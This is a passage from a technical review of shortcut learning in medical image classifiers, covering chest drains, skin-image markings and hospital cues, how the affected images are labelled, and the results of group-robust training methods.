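*German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023) compares the two kinds of label on images from a single institution. A model trained on labels from human readers had an AUC of 0.934, and one trained on labels extracted from reports had an AUC of 0.858. The size of this difference is surprising, because the extraction program had a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 99.1% for pneumothorax. The two training runs may have differed in some other way.

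If the target is wrong, developers can exclude patients with drains, as Graf and colleagues did, or give the model separate outputs for air and drains. Separate outputs seem the better default, because a hospital can combine them differently for emergency warnings and follow-up. Detecting drains is the easier task. Graf and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.977 for standard drains and 0.987 for pigtail catheters, a thinner type with a curled end.

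Even with separate outputs, the air detector may still rely on drains. Graf and colleagues combined three air detectors. The one that used the whole lung region had an AUC of 0.941 both with and without drains, and the one that outlined the air also did no worse without them. But the AUC of the third, which used small patches from the top and bottom of the lungs, fell from 0.946 with drains to 0.878 without. Developers would still have to test the air output separately on patients with and without drains.

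Researchers could settle some of the disagreement by rereading the images that show chest drains, without the report or the patient's history, and recording only whether air remains. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, researchers checked every image by hand but used medical history and other images to decide doubtful cases. That is sensible in a clinic, but it can let knowledge of a patient's treatment influence the label. If a large share of the positive images with drains showed no air, wrong labels would be a bigger part of the problem than the SIIM-ACR counts suggest.

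A series of X-rays of the same patient would be more informative about the model. The CANDID-PTX collection, described in *Curation of the CANDID-PTX Dataset with Free-Text Reports*, outlines air and drains separately and preserves the order of each patient's images. Researchers could follow a model's score from before the drain went in until after it came out. The model is using the lungs if its score falls as the air disappears, and the drain if its score rises when the drain goes in and stays high until the drain comes out. In either case, which target a hospital should choose would still depend on what its doctors will do with the answer.

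## How images were sorted into groups

To form groups, researchers usually need labels showing which images contain the cue, and most medical collections lack them. Researchers can get these labels by reading the images, searching the radiologists' reports or training a program to spot the cue. Some methods instead use clustering to look for groups without cue labels.

### People who read the images

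Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured the drain problem using a radiologist's labels from 2019. These labels cover only images with a pneumothorax, so they identify just one of the two minority groups and miss patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax.

A radiologist's time is expensive, and recognising a drain takes less training than recognising a pneumothorax. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, two data science students with no experience of medical imaging labelled frontal X-rays from CheXpert. They learned what drains look like from a clinical guideline and an illustrated essay on tubes. They worked separately, then discussed their disagreements and discarded any image they still couldn't agree on. They stopped once they had 300 images that showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and the team made the labels public.

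The researchers built three test sets from these labels and three more from the radiologist's labels for ChestX-ray14. Each set contains 300 pneumothorax images and 300 images that show neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The table gives the AUC of a DenseNet-121 trained on 24,000 CheXpert images.

| Pneumothorax images in the test set | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 with a drain | 0.847 | 0.811 |
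| 150 with a drain, 150 without | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| 300 without a drain | 0.767 | 0.655 |

None of the sets includes patients with a chest drain but no pneumothorax. A classifier that relied only on drains would score 1.0 on the first row and 0.5 on the last. Including those patients could lower its score below 0.5, so these sets understate how badly a model that relies on drains can fail.

The largest set of drain labels by non-experts is NEATX (Non-Expert Annotations of Tubes in X-rays). *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes how two team members with no medical background labelled 3,709 pneumothorax images from ChestX-ray14 for drains and 1,011 PadChest images for four kinds of tube. They scored each image from 0 (certainly no tube) to 1 (certainly a tube) in steps of 0.25, and kept the 3,543 ChestX-ray14 images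 on which both were certain.

They compared their PadChest labels with the collection's own, using Cohen's kappa. If two sets of labels agree on a share p_o of the images, and would agree on a share p_e by luck, then:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa was 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes, which enter the windpipe through the neck, and 0.72 for chest drains. It was lower for feeding tubes and for breathing tubes that go in through the mouth. If half of the images showed a drain, a kappa of 0.72 would mean the two sets of labels agreed on 86% of the images. The non-experts may not have caused all of the disagreement on the other 14%, because PadChest's labels come from reports, and a program extracted about 90% of the tube labels.

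Cheplygina and colleagues also say that their labels agree well with a radiologist's, but the evidence is indirect because the non-experts labelled only images that the radiologist had not. The team trained a drain detector on the non-expert labels. Its AUC was 0.921 on other images that the non-experts had labelled and 0.896 on radiologist-labelled images held back until late in the study. The similar scores suggest that the non-experts were looking for the same thing as the radiologist. The non-experts had studied the task carefully, so paid crowd workers might do worse.

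### Labels taken from reports

CheXpert already has a "Support Devices" label, but it covers any device, not only drains. *PCXR-Copilot* (2026) marked the devices in 1,000 children's X-rays, chosen because each showed at least one. Only 354 had a standard chest drain, while 732 had wires in the breastbone from earlier surgery and 423 had a breathing tube. Treating "device" as "drain" would have mislabelled about 65% of these images.

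These patients were children, and many had evidently had chest surgery, but the problem is probably similar in CheXpert. The label is on 56% of all CheXpert X-rays. If about a fifth of all CheXpert X-rays show a drain, as the counts by Olesen and colleagues suggest, drains account for little more than a third of those with the label.

The program that extracts the label from reports is fairly accurate. In *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021), three report-labelling programs reached F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.87 for "Support Devices" on CheXpert's test set. In examples of typical errors from *CheXbert* (2020), the original CheXpert program counted a line as present when the report described its removal, and missed a device that was not on its list of names.

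People also disagree about what counts as a support device. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), one reader marked support devices in 23.9% of 735 MIMIC-CXR images and another in 49.1%. There is less disagreement about drains. *RadPRISM* (2026) records them in a separate field, where agreement was perfect, compared with 0.88 for pneumothorax on the same scale.

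Even a perfect "Support Devices" label would partly separate very ill patients from the rest. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) found that when a report mentioned a device, the odds that the image was otherwise normal were only 0.03 times as high as when it did not, probably because many of these patients were in intensive care. A performance gap between groups based on this label may therefore have little to do with drains.

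Searching the reports for drains works better, but the search has to cover many names. The instructions in *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) list pleural drains, pigtail catheters, thoracostomy tubes and PleurX catheters, among others. For *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), radiologists helped choose the terms, and a program searched the MIMIC-CXR reports for them. The researchers used the results as labels to train a DenseNet-121 to recognise drains, then ran it on ChestX-ray14, which has no drain labels of its own. With the resulting groups, they closely reproduced the gap that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found.

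### Drain detectors

A trained detector can label a hundred thousand images with little effort. Such detectors have shown good accuracy, but only in narrow tests.

| Detector | Labels used for training | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheplygina and colleagues | NEATX | Radiologist's labels, ChestX-ray14 | AUC 0.896 |
| Zhao and colleagues | NEATX | Other NEATX images | Sensitivity 100%, accuracy 97.1% |
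| Kina and Petersen | The students' CheXpert labels | 60 CheXpert images | AUC 0.84 |

The ChestX-ray14 part of NEATX contains only images with a pneumothorax. Researchers who need drain labels for images without a pneumothorax have to use a detector that was not trained on such images. Sourget and colleagues did this for the ChestX-ray14 test set, and Pedersen and colleagues later used the same labels. The detector labelled 10,494 of the 22,931 images without a pneumothorax (46%) as showing a drain.

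This share seems implausibly high, because only 11% of the images without a pneumothorax in SIIM-ACR, which comes from the same collection, show a drain. If the true share were 11% here too, at least three quarters of the detector's "drain" labels would be wrong. The official test set may contain sicker patients, so the error is probably smaller, but it could still be large. The detector was trained on images in which drains were common, which may have biased it towards predicting them. Pedersen and colleagues found that it also missed some small drains near the edge of the image.

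Zhao and colleagues chose a low cut-off, so their detector labelled images as drained even when the evidence was slight. It found every drain in the held-out NEATX images, so its only errors were undrained images labelled as drained. These errors remove some patients from the group with an undrained pneumothorax, but they don't add the wrong patients to it. They do add undrained patients to the other minority group, drained patients without a pneumothorax, and this test could not measure how many.

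Kina and Petersen's detector was less accurate, and with only 60 test images its true AUC could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.74 and 0.94. They therefore kept only the CheXpert images with the highest-confidence predictions, discarding every image that scored between the 10th and 90th percentiles of their validation scores.

If half of the images show a drain, and the scores of images with and without drains follow normal distributions of equal spread, then with an AUC of 0.84 a single cut-off would mislabel about 24% of images. Among the images with the lowest and highest tenths of scores, only about 6% would be mislabelled. Fewer than half of the images from patients without a pneumothorax show a drain, so "drain" labels are less reliable for those images.

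This filter makes the sample less typical because it keeps the images in which a drain is most obviously present or absent. A test on them may therefore not reflect how a classifier handles a faint or partly hidden drain. Kina and Petersen also kept one image per patient and preferred images from the minority groups. Their CheXpert test set had equal numbers of images from all four groups.

Newer methods use language-model agents to label drains, as in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*.

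### Rulers and ink

Skin images have no radiology reports to search, but their cues are easy to see. For *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei combined 35,574 images from the ISIC challenges of 2017 and 2020. They wrote a program that found many of the ink markings by looking for pixels of certain colours, then picked out the rest by hand from the images it had classed as unmarked. The program failed on rulers, probably because hairs have similar colours, so they labelled every image for rulers by hand. They describe this work as quick and accurate, but don't report how often two people would agree on the labels.

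Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei first used their labels to strengthen the link between the cues and malignancy in the training set. They removed the benign images with ink and duplicated the malignant ones with ink, until ink affected the network about as much as it had affected the commercial network in Heidelberg. They did the same with rulers. Then they used the labels to train networks whose internal features contained as little information as possible about the cue, and tested them on the Heidelberg lesions. The table shows the AUC, with the best of three such methods for each cue.

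| Cue | Ordinary training, no cue | Ordinary training, cue present | Best method, cue present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.957 |
| Ruler | 0.999 | 0.831 | 0.958 |

The labels were good enough to recover more than half of the loss from each cue. But the researchers had created the bias themselves, so the results don't show how much the methods would help on the original collection.

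For a third cue, the camera, they needed no hand labels. ISIC told them that an image's dimensions are a good clue to where it came from, so they used the eight most common sizes, which cover 98% of the images, as camera labels. However, two cameras may produce images of the same size, and other collections may resize their images before release.

### Groups found without cue labels

All these approaches require someone to suspect a particular cue first. Clustering doesn't, which is why Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried it on drains. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, turned the idea into a training method called GEORGE. It works in four steps:

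1. Train an ordinary classifier on the diagnosis labels.
2. For each image, take the output of the classifier's last hidden layer and compress it to a few dimensions.
3. Cluster the images within each diagnosis. A program chooses the number of clusters by checking how much closer images are to their own cluster than to the next one, and then looks for small clusters it may have missed.
4. Train a second classifier with the clusters as groups.

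The second classifier minimises the loss in whichever group g it currently does worst on:

minimise max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

The clustering may find the right groups because a classifier's output depends only on its features. If the classifier does worse on one subset of images than on another with the same diagnosis, the features of the two subsets must differ. A larger gap in performance makes the subsets easier to separate.

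GEORGE separated ISIC images with coloured plasters from those without, using no labels for the plasters. After the researchers merged the clusters that mostly lacked plasters, over 99% of the images in the merged cluster had none, and it contained over 97% of all benign images without plasters. In 70% of the runs, GEORGE also found a group that the researchers had not defined in advance. At least 77% of the lesions in this cluster had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in each of the others.

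The second classifier was no better for it. The table gives the AUC for malignant images against different sets of benign ones.

| Training | All benign | Benign, no plaster | Benign, needed a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.957 | 0.922 | 0.875 |
| GEORGE | 0.927 | 0.912 | 0.876 |
| Same objective with true group labels | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.875 |

True labels did not help either, so poor clustering can't be the reason. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish subsets that a classifier handles poorly because they are rare from subsets that resemble the other class. Extra weight in training helps only with the first kind. Benign moles that doctors chose to biopsy are probably of the second kind, since they looked worrying to the doctors. The clusters were still useful for auditing, because they showed that easy images with plasters had inflated the score of 0.957.

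Someone still has to interpret the clusters. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise called CAPRA. The user names the properties that might matter, such as age, sex or the view of the X-ray, and supplies labels for a small part of the data. CAPRA trains a separate predictor for each property and uses the labelled part to correct its probabilities:

q = (1 − λ) × p + λ × c

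Here p is the predictor's adjusted probability for a given property value. The labelled images provide c, which reflects how often that value was correct when the predictor gave the same answer. CAPRA also scores how sure each prediction is, from 0 for an even guess to 1 for certainty. For a property with two values, a 95% prediction scores about 0.71. Uncertain images therefore count for less when CAPRA is used to determine which groups need more weight, whereas with yes-or-no labels they count as much as any other image.

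CAPRA needed few labels. On retinal photographs, most of the benefit came from raising the labelled share from 2% to 5%. On HAM10000, the location of the lesion was the property most closely tied to errors, and CAPRA's groups matched it for 81.7% of images, compared with 27.8% for a method that clusters heat maps. On CheXpert, the heat-map method did better, matching the direction of the X-ray beam for 84.2% of images, compared with 70.5% for CAPRA.

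When the researchers added CAPRA to five group-robustness methods on three collections, worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 combinations, but the best result on HAM10000 was only 49.4%. None of the properties they tested was a drain, ruler or ink mark. The same steps could be used for drains with a small set of hand labels, but how well they would work is unknown.

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, use neither cue labels nor a classifier's features. They describe each X-ray by how much of its signal is coarse shading and how much is fine detail. To do this, they take the Fourier transform F, which breaks the image into waves of different frequencies, and average its magnitude over all waves of the same frequency r:

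P(r) = average of |F(u, v)| over all (u, v) at distance r from zero frequency

They then clustered images whose profiles P had a similar shape. For comparison, they also made random clusters with the same sizes and the same mix of diagnoses. A classifier's AUC varied more between the frequency clusters than between the random ones, sometimes nearly twice as much, so the profiles contain information about where the classifier fails.

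Their most striking result is for pleural effusion in ChestX-ray14, using a classifier trained on CheXpert. Its AUC was 0.835 overall and between 0.824 and 0.863 when they divided the images by age, sex or view, but 0.645 in the worst group they found by frequency. That matches the AUC they report for outliers, a leftover group made by merging every cluster of fewer than ten images. The worst group is therefore likely to be a mixture of unusual images with no single cue in common.

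The method is better suited to hospital image style than to drains, because scanner settings change the balance of frequencies across the whole image. A drain is small, and the averaging discards its position.

### When most of the minority group is mislabelled

Even when a drain detector is right 95% of the time, its errors do far more damage in a small group than in a large one. Suppose 1,000 images show a pneumothorax, 980 with a drain and 20 without, and 5% of the drain labels are wrong in each group. The group labelled "no drain" would then contain 68 images, 49 of which do show a drain, while the group labelled "drain" would contain 932 images, of which only one is mislabelled.

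| | Labelled "drain" | Labelled "no drain" |
|---|---|---|
| Has a drain (980) | 931 | 49 |
| Has no drain (20) | 1 | 19 |

The "no drain" group now has 68 images, and 49 of them, or 72%, show a drain. In general, if the true minority is a share m of the images and a share e of the labels is wrong, the share of the labelled minority that really belongs there is

(1 − e)m / ((1 − e)m + e(1 − m))

When the labelling error rate, e, equals the minority's share of the images, m, exactly half of the images labelled as minority are labelled correctly. When e is larger than m, most of them are mislabelled. In SIIM-ACR, 26% of the pneumothorax images have no drain, so with a 5% error rate, 87% of those labelled as having no drain would be correct. The problem is worst in collections where the cue and the diagnosis almost always occur together, which is also where a classifier is most likely to rely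 on the cue.

Training can tolerate a good deal of this label noise. Suppose a method gives the two labelled groups equal weight. With perfect labels, the 20 undrained images would get 50% of the total weight. With the noisy labels they get 14%, since drained images make up most of the "no drain" group, but that is still seven times the 2% they would get in ordinary training.

Similarly, one of GEORGE's clusters on Waterbirds contained nearly all the waterbirds on land, but these could make up as little as 19% of the cluster. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 63.3% to 76.2%.

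A reported score is much less forgiving. Suppose that a classifier detects 95% of the drained cases and 40% of the undrained ones. Its accuracy in the labelled "no drain" group would be

(49 × 0.95 + 19 × 0.40) / 68 ≈ 80%

so a serious failure looks like a modest one. If a better training method raised the true figure from 40% to 70%, the reported figure would rise only from 80% to 88%. A method that improved only the drained cases, from 95% to 100%, would raise it by almost four points without helping a single undrained patient.

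Measuring accuracy in the worst cluster understated GEORGE's gain on Waterbirds too. Sohoni and colleagues found that ordinary training scored 76.8% on this measure and GEORGE 78.3%, a gain of 1.5 points. In the worst true group, the gain was about 13 points.

In principle, researchers can correct for label noise if they know the error rates. In the example, they could work backwards from 80% to the true 40%. But they need hand labels to learn the error rates, and the correction multiplies any random error in the score by about 3.6. It also assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent of the classifier's. Both may miss a faint drain. The classifier then performs on the mislabelled images as it does on undrained ones, and the method overcorrects the score.

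Hand labels are therefore most valuable in the test set. Cheplygina and colleagues, who are stricter, recommend non-expert labels for training but say nobody should use them to claim that one algorithm is better than another.

A detector can still reduce the work of labelling a test set. In the example, a radiologist who read only the 68 images labelled "no drain" would remove the 49 that were wrongly labelled and keep 19 of the 20 that truly had no drain. Reading a random sample of the other 932 would show whether the detector had missed many more. Even with perfect labels, 20 undrained cases are too few to measure accuracy precisely. If a classifier detects 8 of them, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from 19% to 64%.

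## Test sets that fix how strongly hospital predicts diagnosis

The hospital is the easiest cue to label, because researchers who combine collections know which one each image came from and don't have to search the images or train a detector. They also choose how many images to put in each group, which lets them build datasets where the hospital predicts the diagnosis with a known strength in training and a different strength at test.

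### The recipe

1. Pool X-rays from two hospitals, A and B, and keep equal numbers with and without pneumonia.
2. Choose a share, such as 90%. Take 90% of the pneumonia images from A and 90% of the images without pneumonia from B. The remaining 10% of each class comes from the other hospital.
3. Train a classifier on this set.
4. Test it on new patients with a different share. At 50% the hospital gives no information about the diagnosis, and at 10% the link is reversed.

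If t is the share in the test set, the four groups make up these fractions of it:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | t / 2 | (1 − t) / 2 |
| No pneumonia | (1 − t) / 2 | t / 2 |

Now imagine a program that reads only the hospital, and answers "pneumonia" for every image from A and "no pneumonia" for every image from B. With 1,000 images in each set, it does as follows:

| Group | Training shares (90/10) | Equal shares | Reversed shares (10/90) | Program's answer |
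|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, A | 450 | 250 | 50 | Right |
| Pneumonia, B | 50 | 250 | 450 | Wrong |
| No pneumonia, A | 50 | 250 | 450 | Wrong |
| No pneumonia, B | 450 | 250 | 50 | Right |
| **Program's accuracy** | 90% | 50% | 10% | |

Its accuracy is always t, and so is its AUC. A real classifier also learns something about the lungs. Let M be its average accuracy in the two groups where the hospital points to the right diagnosis, and R its average accuracy in the two minority groups. Then:

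Accuracy at share t = t × M + (1 − t) × R

Scores at two different shares are therefore enough to work out M and R.

### Pneumonia at Stanford and in Boston

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, controlled how strongly hospital predicted diagnosis in images from CheXpert (Stanford) and MIMIC-CXR (Boston). In training, 90% of the pneumonia images came from Boston and 90% of the healthy ones from Stanford. The test set reversed these shares. The researchers used 12,446 training images and 400 test images, and shrank each one to 32 × 32 pixels.

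Their training method, NuRD (nuisance-randomized distillation), doesn't require hospital labels. Scanners and departments also leave traces that the collections don't record, so the researchers used the image's outer border, four pixels wide, as a stand-in for hospital, scanner and department. They assumed that the border contains no sign of pneumonia, which is plausible but not certain, since the images are so small that the border makes up 44% of each one.

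In the first step, a network estimates the probability of each diagnosis y from the border alone, and every image gets the weight

w = P(y) / P(y | border)

If the border revealed the hospital perfectly, images in the two large groups would get a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56, and those in the two minority groups would get 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. In the example above, each of the four groups would then have a total weight of 250, as if the shares were equal. The second step trains a classifier on the weighted images and penalizes it if its features and the diagnosis, taken together, still carry information about the border.

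The first two columns of results are measured accuracies, and the last two follow from the formula for M and R.

| Training | Training shares | Reversed shares | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that reads only the hospital | 90% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary training | 89% | 37% | 96% | 31% |
| NuRD, weighted images | 75% | 61% | 77% | 59% |
| NuRD, generated images | 70% | 41% | 74% | 37% |

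The model trained in the ordinary way relied heavily, but not completely, on the hospital. NuRD with weights nearly doubled accuracy in the minority groups and lowered it by about 19 points in the others. At equal shares, the formula predicts 68% accuracy for NuRD with weights, matching what Puli and colleagues measured on weighted held-out images. The version in the last row used artificial X-rays from an image generator instead of weights, and its score varied more from run to run.

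Cropping out the border did not solve the problem. A network with ordinary training that was given only the centre of each image scored 39% on the reversed test, so the centre also contains information about the source.

It is hard to say how good 61% is. For a similar test on Waterbirds, the researchers trained a reference network on data with no link between bird and background. It scored 90%, compared with 83% for NuRD and 66% for ordinary training. They didn't train one for the X-rays because they couldn't identify every factor linked to the diagnosis within each hospital. Pneumonia may also be hard to see in 32 × 32 pixels, which would make networks more likely to rely on the hospital than at the usual 224 × 224.

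### A larger set in which pneumonia is rare

*Change is Hard* (2023), a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, includes a much larger version of this task called CXRMultisite. It has 338,134 images for training, 19,891 for validation and 39,781 for testing. The shares are again 90/10, but the classes are not balanced. *Change is Hard* reports the sizes of the largest and smallest groups, and the other two can be calculated from the shares.

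| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| No pneumonia, main hospital | 299,089 |
| No pneumonia, other hospital | about 33,200 |
| Pneumonia, other hospital | about 5,200 |
| Pneumonia, main hospital | 574 |

The main hospital must be the one in Boston, because the largest group has more images than the paper's total for CheXpert (222,792). This conflicts with the paper's statement that most of the healthy images come from CheXpert.

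The images are split randomly into training and test sets, so each group makes up about the same share of both, and only worst-group accuracy reveals reliance on the hospital cue. That measure is harder to interpret here than in the balanced task because pneumonia is rare, appearing in only 13% of images even at the hospital where it is more common. A model that used only the hospital would be most accurate if it always predicted "no pneumonia", which is right for 98% of the images but wrong for every patient with pneumonia at either hospital. A low worst-group score can therefore come from the rarity of pneumonia as well as from the hospital cue, and *Change is Hard* lists both problems for this dataset. The smallest group also has only about 68 test images, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 12 points in either direction.

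*Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) uses two training sets. In one, 90% of the pneumonia patients came from the NIH, and in the other, 80% did. The rest came from a women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou, China. In the test set, only 10% came from the NIH. Because the percentage differs between the two training sets, a training method can look for features whose relation to pneumonia is the same in both, which rules out the hospital.

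### Scanner strength and orientation in breast MRI

The method also works within one hospital. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) uses MRI scans of more than 900 breast cancer patients at Duke University. Each scan has about 250 slices, and the task is to tell whether a slice contains a tumour. The dataset leaves out slices near the tumour's edge, where the label would be doubtful.

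Some datasets link a cue to the diagnosis in 100% of training and validation images. In one, every tumour slice came from a 1.5-tesla scanner and every tumour-free slice came from a 3-tesla scanner. In another, all the tumour slices had one vertical orientation and all the tumour-free slices had the opposite one. The test patients were a random sample in which the cue was not linked to the diagnosis. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50.

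| Cue tied to the label | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (three training sets of different sizes) | 71–76% | 77–82% |
| Field strength | 99% | 52% |
| Vertical orientation | 100% | 52% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Menopausal status | 85% | 71% |
| Type of surgery | 70% | 74% |

A vision transformer, a newer type of network, gave similar results. In ten repeats of the field-strength and orientation experiments, each with different patients, validation accuracy was always close to 100% and test accuracy close to 50%.

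A score of 50% is what a classifier that reads only the field strength should get. If a share f of both tumour and tumour-free slices comes from 1.5-tesla scanners, and the test set has equal numbers of each, then:

Accuracy = ½ × f + ½ × (1 − f) = 50%

The researchers could not visually distinguish images from the two kinds of scanner, so someone looking through the training set would probably have missed the problem. It did not show up on the validation set either.

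In the last three rows of the table, ethnicity, menopausal status and type of surgery also predicted the training labels perfectly, yet test accuracy stayed above 70%. These traits are presumably much harder to detect in a slice than field strength. Even a perfect correlation does limited harm if the network can't easily detect the cue. Some of the drop in accuracy for ethnicity may be due to its training set, which was the smallest.

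### Varying the strength of the link

A fixed share also lets researchers measure a dose-response curve, which shows how performance changes as the link grows stronger. The curve is informative only if they vary the share in training. Puli and colleagues varied it at test, and found that models trained the ordinary way got worse quickly as the test set became less like the training set. But by the formula above, accuracy in such a test has to follow a straight line between M and R, so the points in between add little information beyond the two endpoints.

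Zech and colleagues varied the training data when they changed the pneumonia rates at two hospitals. The most systematic version uses microscope slides of tissue instead of X-rays. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, took four cancer datasets with slides from two centres each, and tested six frozen encoders pretrained on such slides. They measured the link between centre and diagnosis with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). For balanced classes and a share r,

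V = 2r − 1

so the 90/10 tasks have a V of 0.8. They trained classifiers at V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 with the same number of slides, and always tested on slides without the link.

Accuracy fell for all the encoders as V rose, but by very different amounts. On breast cancer slides, CONCH and KEEP, which were trained with text as well as images, stayed fairly accurate at high V, while most of the others became much less accurate. Carretero and colleagues summarised each curve by the area under it, which averages accuracy over all values of V and would be 50 for guessing. With the better of two classifiers, CONCH had the highest average over the four datasets, at 85.0, and KAIKO the lowest, at 67.3.

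The curves are more useful than the area under them, because the area mixes diagnostic skill with robustness. A model that is 75% accurate at every V has the same area as one whose accuracy falls linearly from 100% to 50%, although only the second depends on the centre.

### What happens at natural disease rates

All these experiments set the link between hospital and diagnosis by hand. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead tested the effect of adding a second hospital's X-rays to the training set. They used four X-ray collections (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest). For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, they trained one DenseNet-121 on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second. They compared the two models' worst-group accuracy across four groups (patients with and without the disease at each of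 the two hospitals).

This should favour the larger training set, because the added images come from the hospital that supplies half of the groups. Adding them still lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings. The largest drops tended to come from adding a hospital where the disease was rarer. Adding the second hospital almost always made an enlarged heart easier to detect, but it seldom did so for pneumonia.

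Compton and colleagues blame the hospital cue. In 37 of the 47 settings, accuracy rose in the groups where the hospital cue matched the correct diagnosis and fell in the other two groups. In 44 of the 47, the group with the lowest accuracy was one where relying on the cue would give the wrong diagnosis.

Most of these diseases are rare, and the classifiers missed most cases, with a median worst-group accuracy of 16% for pneumonia. Some of the loss may arise because adding a hospital where the disease is rarer makes any classifier less likely to report it, whether or not the classifier can identify the hospital. This effect alone would raise accuracy for healthy patients at both hospitals and lower it for sick patients at both. That doesn't fit the pattern in the 37 settings well, so the hospital cue probably played a part too.

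The team then balanced the data by removing healthy images from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates were equal. For pneumonia in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, this means removing about 124,000 of CheXpert's 192,000 images to raise its rate from 2.4% to 6.8%. They also repeated both comparisons with the training set size held constant.

| Training set | Settings in which two hospitals did worse than one |
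|---|---|
| Pooled | 43% |
| Pooled, size held constant | 51% |
| Balanced | 27% |
| Balanced, size held constant | 16% |

Balancing raised worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 settings where adding the second hospital's data had hurt, but the result beat training on one hospital in only 33 of those. It helped most where the disease rates were furthest apart. In the 61 settings where the second hospital's data had helped, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy 26 times, probably because it discarded images. Balancing also raises the overall disease rate, from 4.9% to 6.8% in the pneumonia example, so some of its benefit may come from classifiers that report disease more readily.

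Balancing can also fail for a reason that has nothing to do with lost images. Suppose that pneumonia adds 1 to the brightness of a lung, and that hospital A's scanner also adds 1:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 2 | 1 |
| No pneumonia | 1 | 0 |

A classifier that uses only brightness can identify the diagnosis from a reading of 0 or 2, but must guess when the reading is 1. Even after training on balanced data, it is right 75% of the time at equal shares, 95% at the 90/10 shares and 55% at the reversed shares. A classifier that could also recognise the hospital would subtract the scanner's effect and always be right. Puli and colleagues prove that such mixed features can make a classifier trained on balanced data worse than one that ignores the image, which is why NuRD has a second step after the weighting. Compton and colleagues likewise found that balancing failed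 most often for atelectasis, where the hospital could be predicted from the network's features slightly less well than for other diseases (93% against 99%).

### How extreme is 90/10?

The artificial and natural links can be compared by their odds ratios, the odds of disease at one hospital divided by the odds at the other. With 90/10 shares, the odds ratio is 9 × 9 = 81, whether or not the classes are balanced. The other figures follow from the disease rates in Zech et al. and Compton et al.

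| Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| 90/10 shares | 81 |
| Pneumonia, Mount Sinai and NIH | 43 |
| Pneumothorax, CheXpert and PadChest | 33 |
| Pneumonia, MIMIC-CXR and NIH | 5.5 |
| Pneumonia, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert | 2.9 |
| Pneumonia, wards and emergency department at Mount Sinai | 1.4 |

The 90/10 link is far stronger than the natural one in the two collections that Puli and colleagues combined, but only about twice as strong as the strongest natural links. The reversal is less realistic. In the balanced task, the pneumonia rate falls from 90% in training to 10% at test among the Boston images, and rises from 10% to 90% among the Stanford images. A hospital may replace its scanners or start admitting sicker patients, but it's hard to think of a change that would swap the two rates. The reversed score is best read as a sensitive test of reliance on the hospital, not as a forecast of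 accuracy at a new one.

Every patient in SpurBreast has cancer, and a full scan normally supplies both tumour and tumour-free slices, so in ordinary use the scanner's field strength would hardly predict the label. Strong links also limit how much data can be used. Carretero and colleagues had only 39 slides of the rarer breast cancer, 18 from one centre and 21 from the other. At V = 1, all slides of that cancer must come from one centre, which leaves at most 21 for training and can lower accuracy by itself.

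Fixing the shares doesn't make the hospitals alike in other ways. The patients in Guangzhou were probably much younger than those at the NIH, so a classifier might fail on the reversed test because pneumonia looks different in children. Labelling rules can differ too. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are a better pair in this respect because they use the same set of labels, assigned by the same program, as *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) points out. Their radiologists may still write reports differently.

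Researchers could help separate these explanations by training one classifier with most of its pneumonia cases from Boston and another with most from Stanford, then testing both on equal shares from each hospital. If pneumonia is harder to see in the Stanford images, both classifiers should miss more of it there. If the classifiers rely on the hospital cue, each should miss more pneumonia at the hospital that supplied fewer of its training cases.

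## Training methods that use groups, and their results on medical images

Researchers who know which images contain a cue can use that knowledge in training as well as testing. Most group-robustness methods either give some images more weight than others or change the features that a classifier uses. On medical images, giving the small groups more weight has achieved most of the improvement that more elaborate methods do.

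| Method | What it changes | Cue labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or subsampling | How much each group counts | Every training image |
| Group DRO | How much each group counts, adjusted during training | Every training image |
| Just Train Twice | How much a first model's errors count | None for training |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | The last layer only | A small held-out set |
| Cue removal | The network's internal features | Training images, or a sample of them |

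Developers usually want cue labels for the validation images too, because they use those images to choose each method's settings.

### Reweighting and subsampling

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each image by a weight that depends on the image's group. With G groups, n images in total and n_g images in group g:

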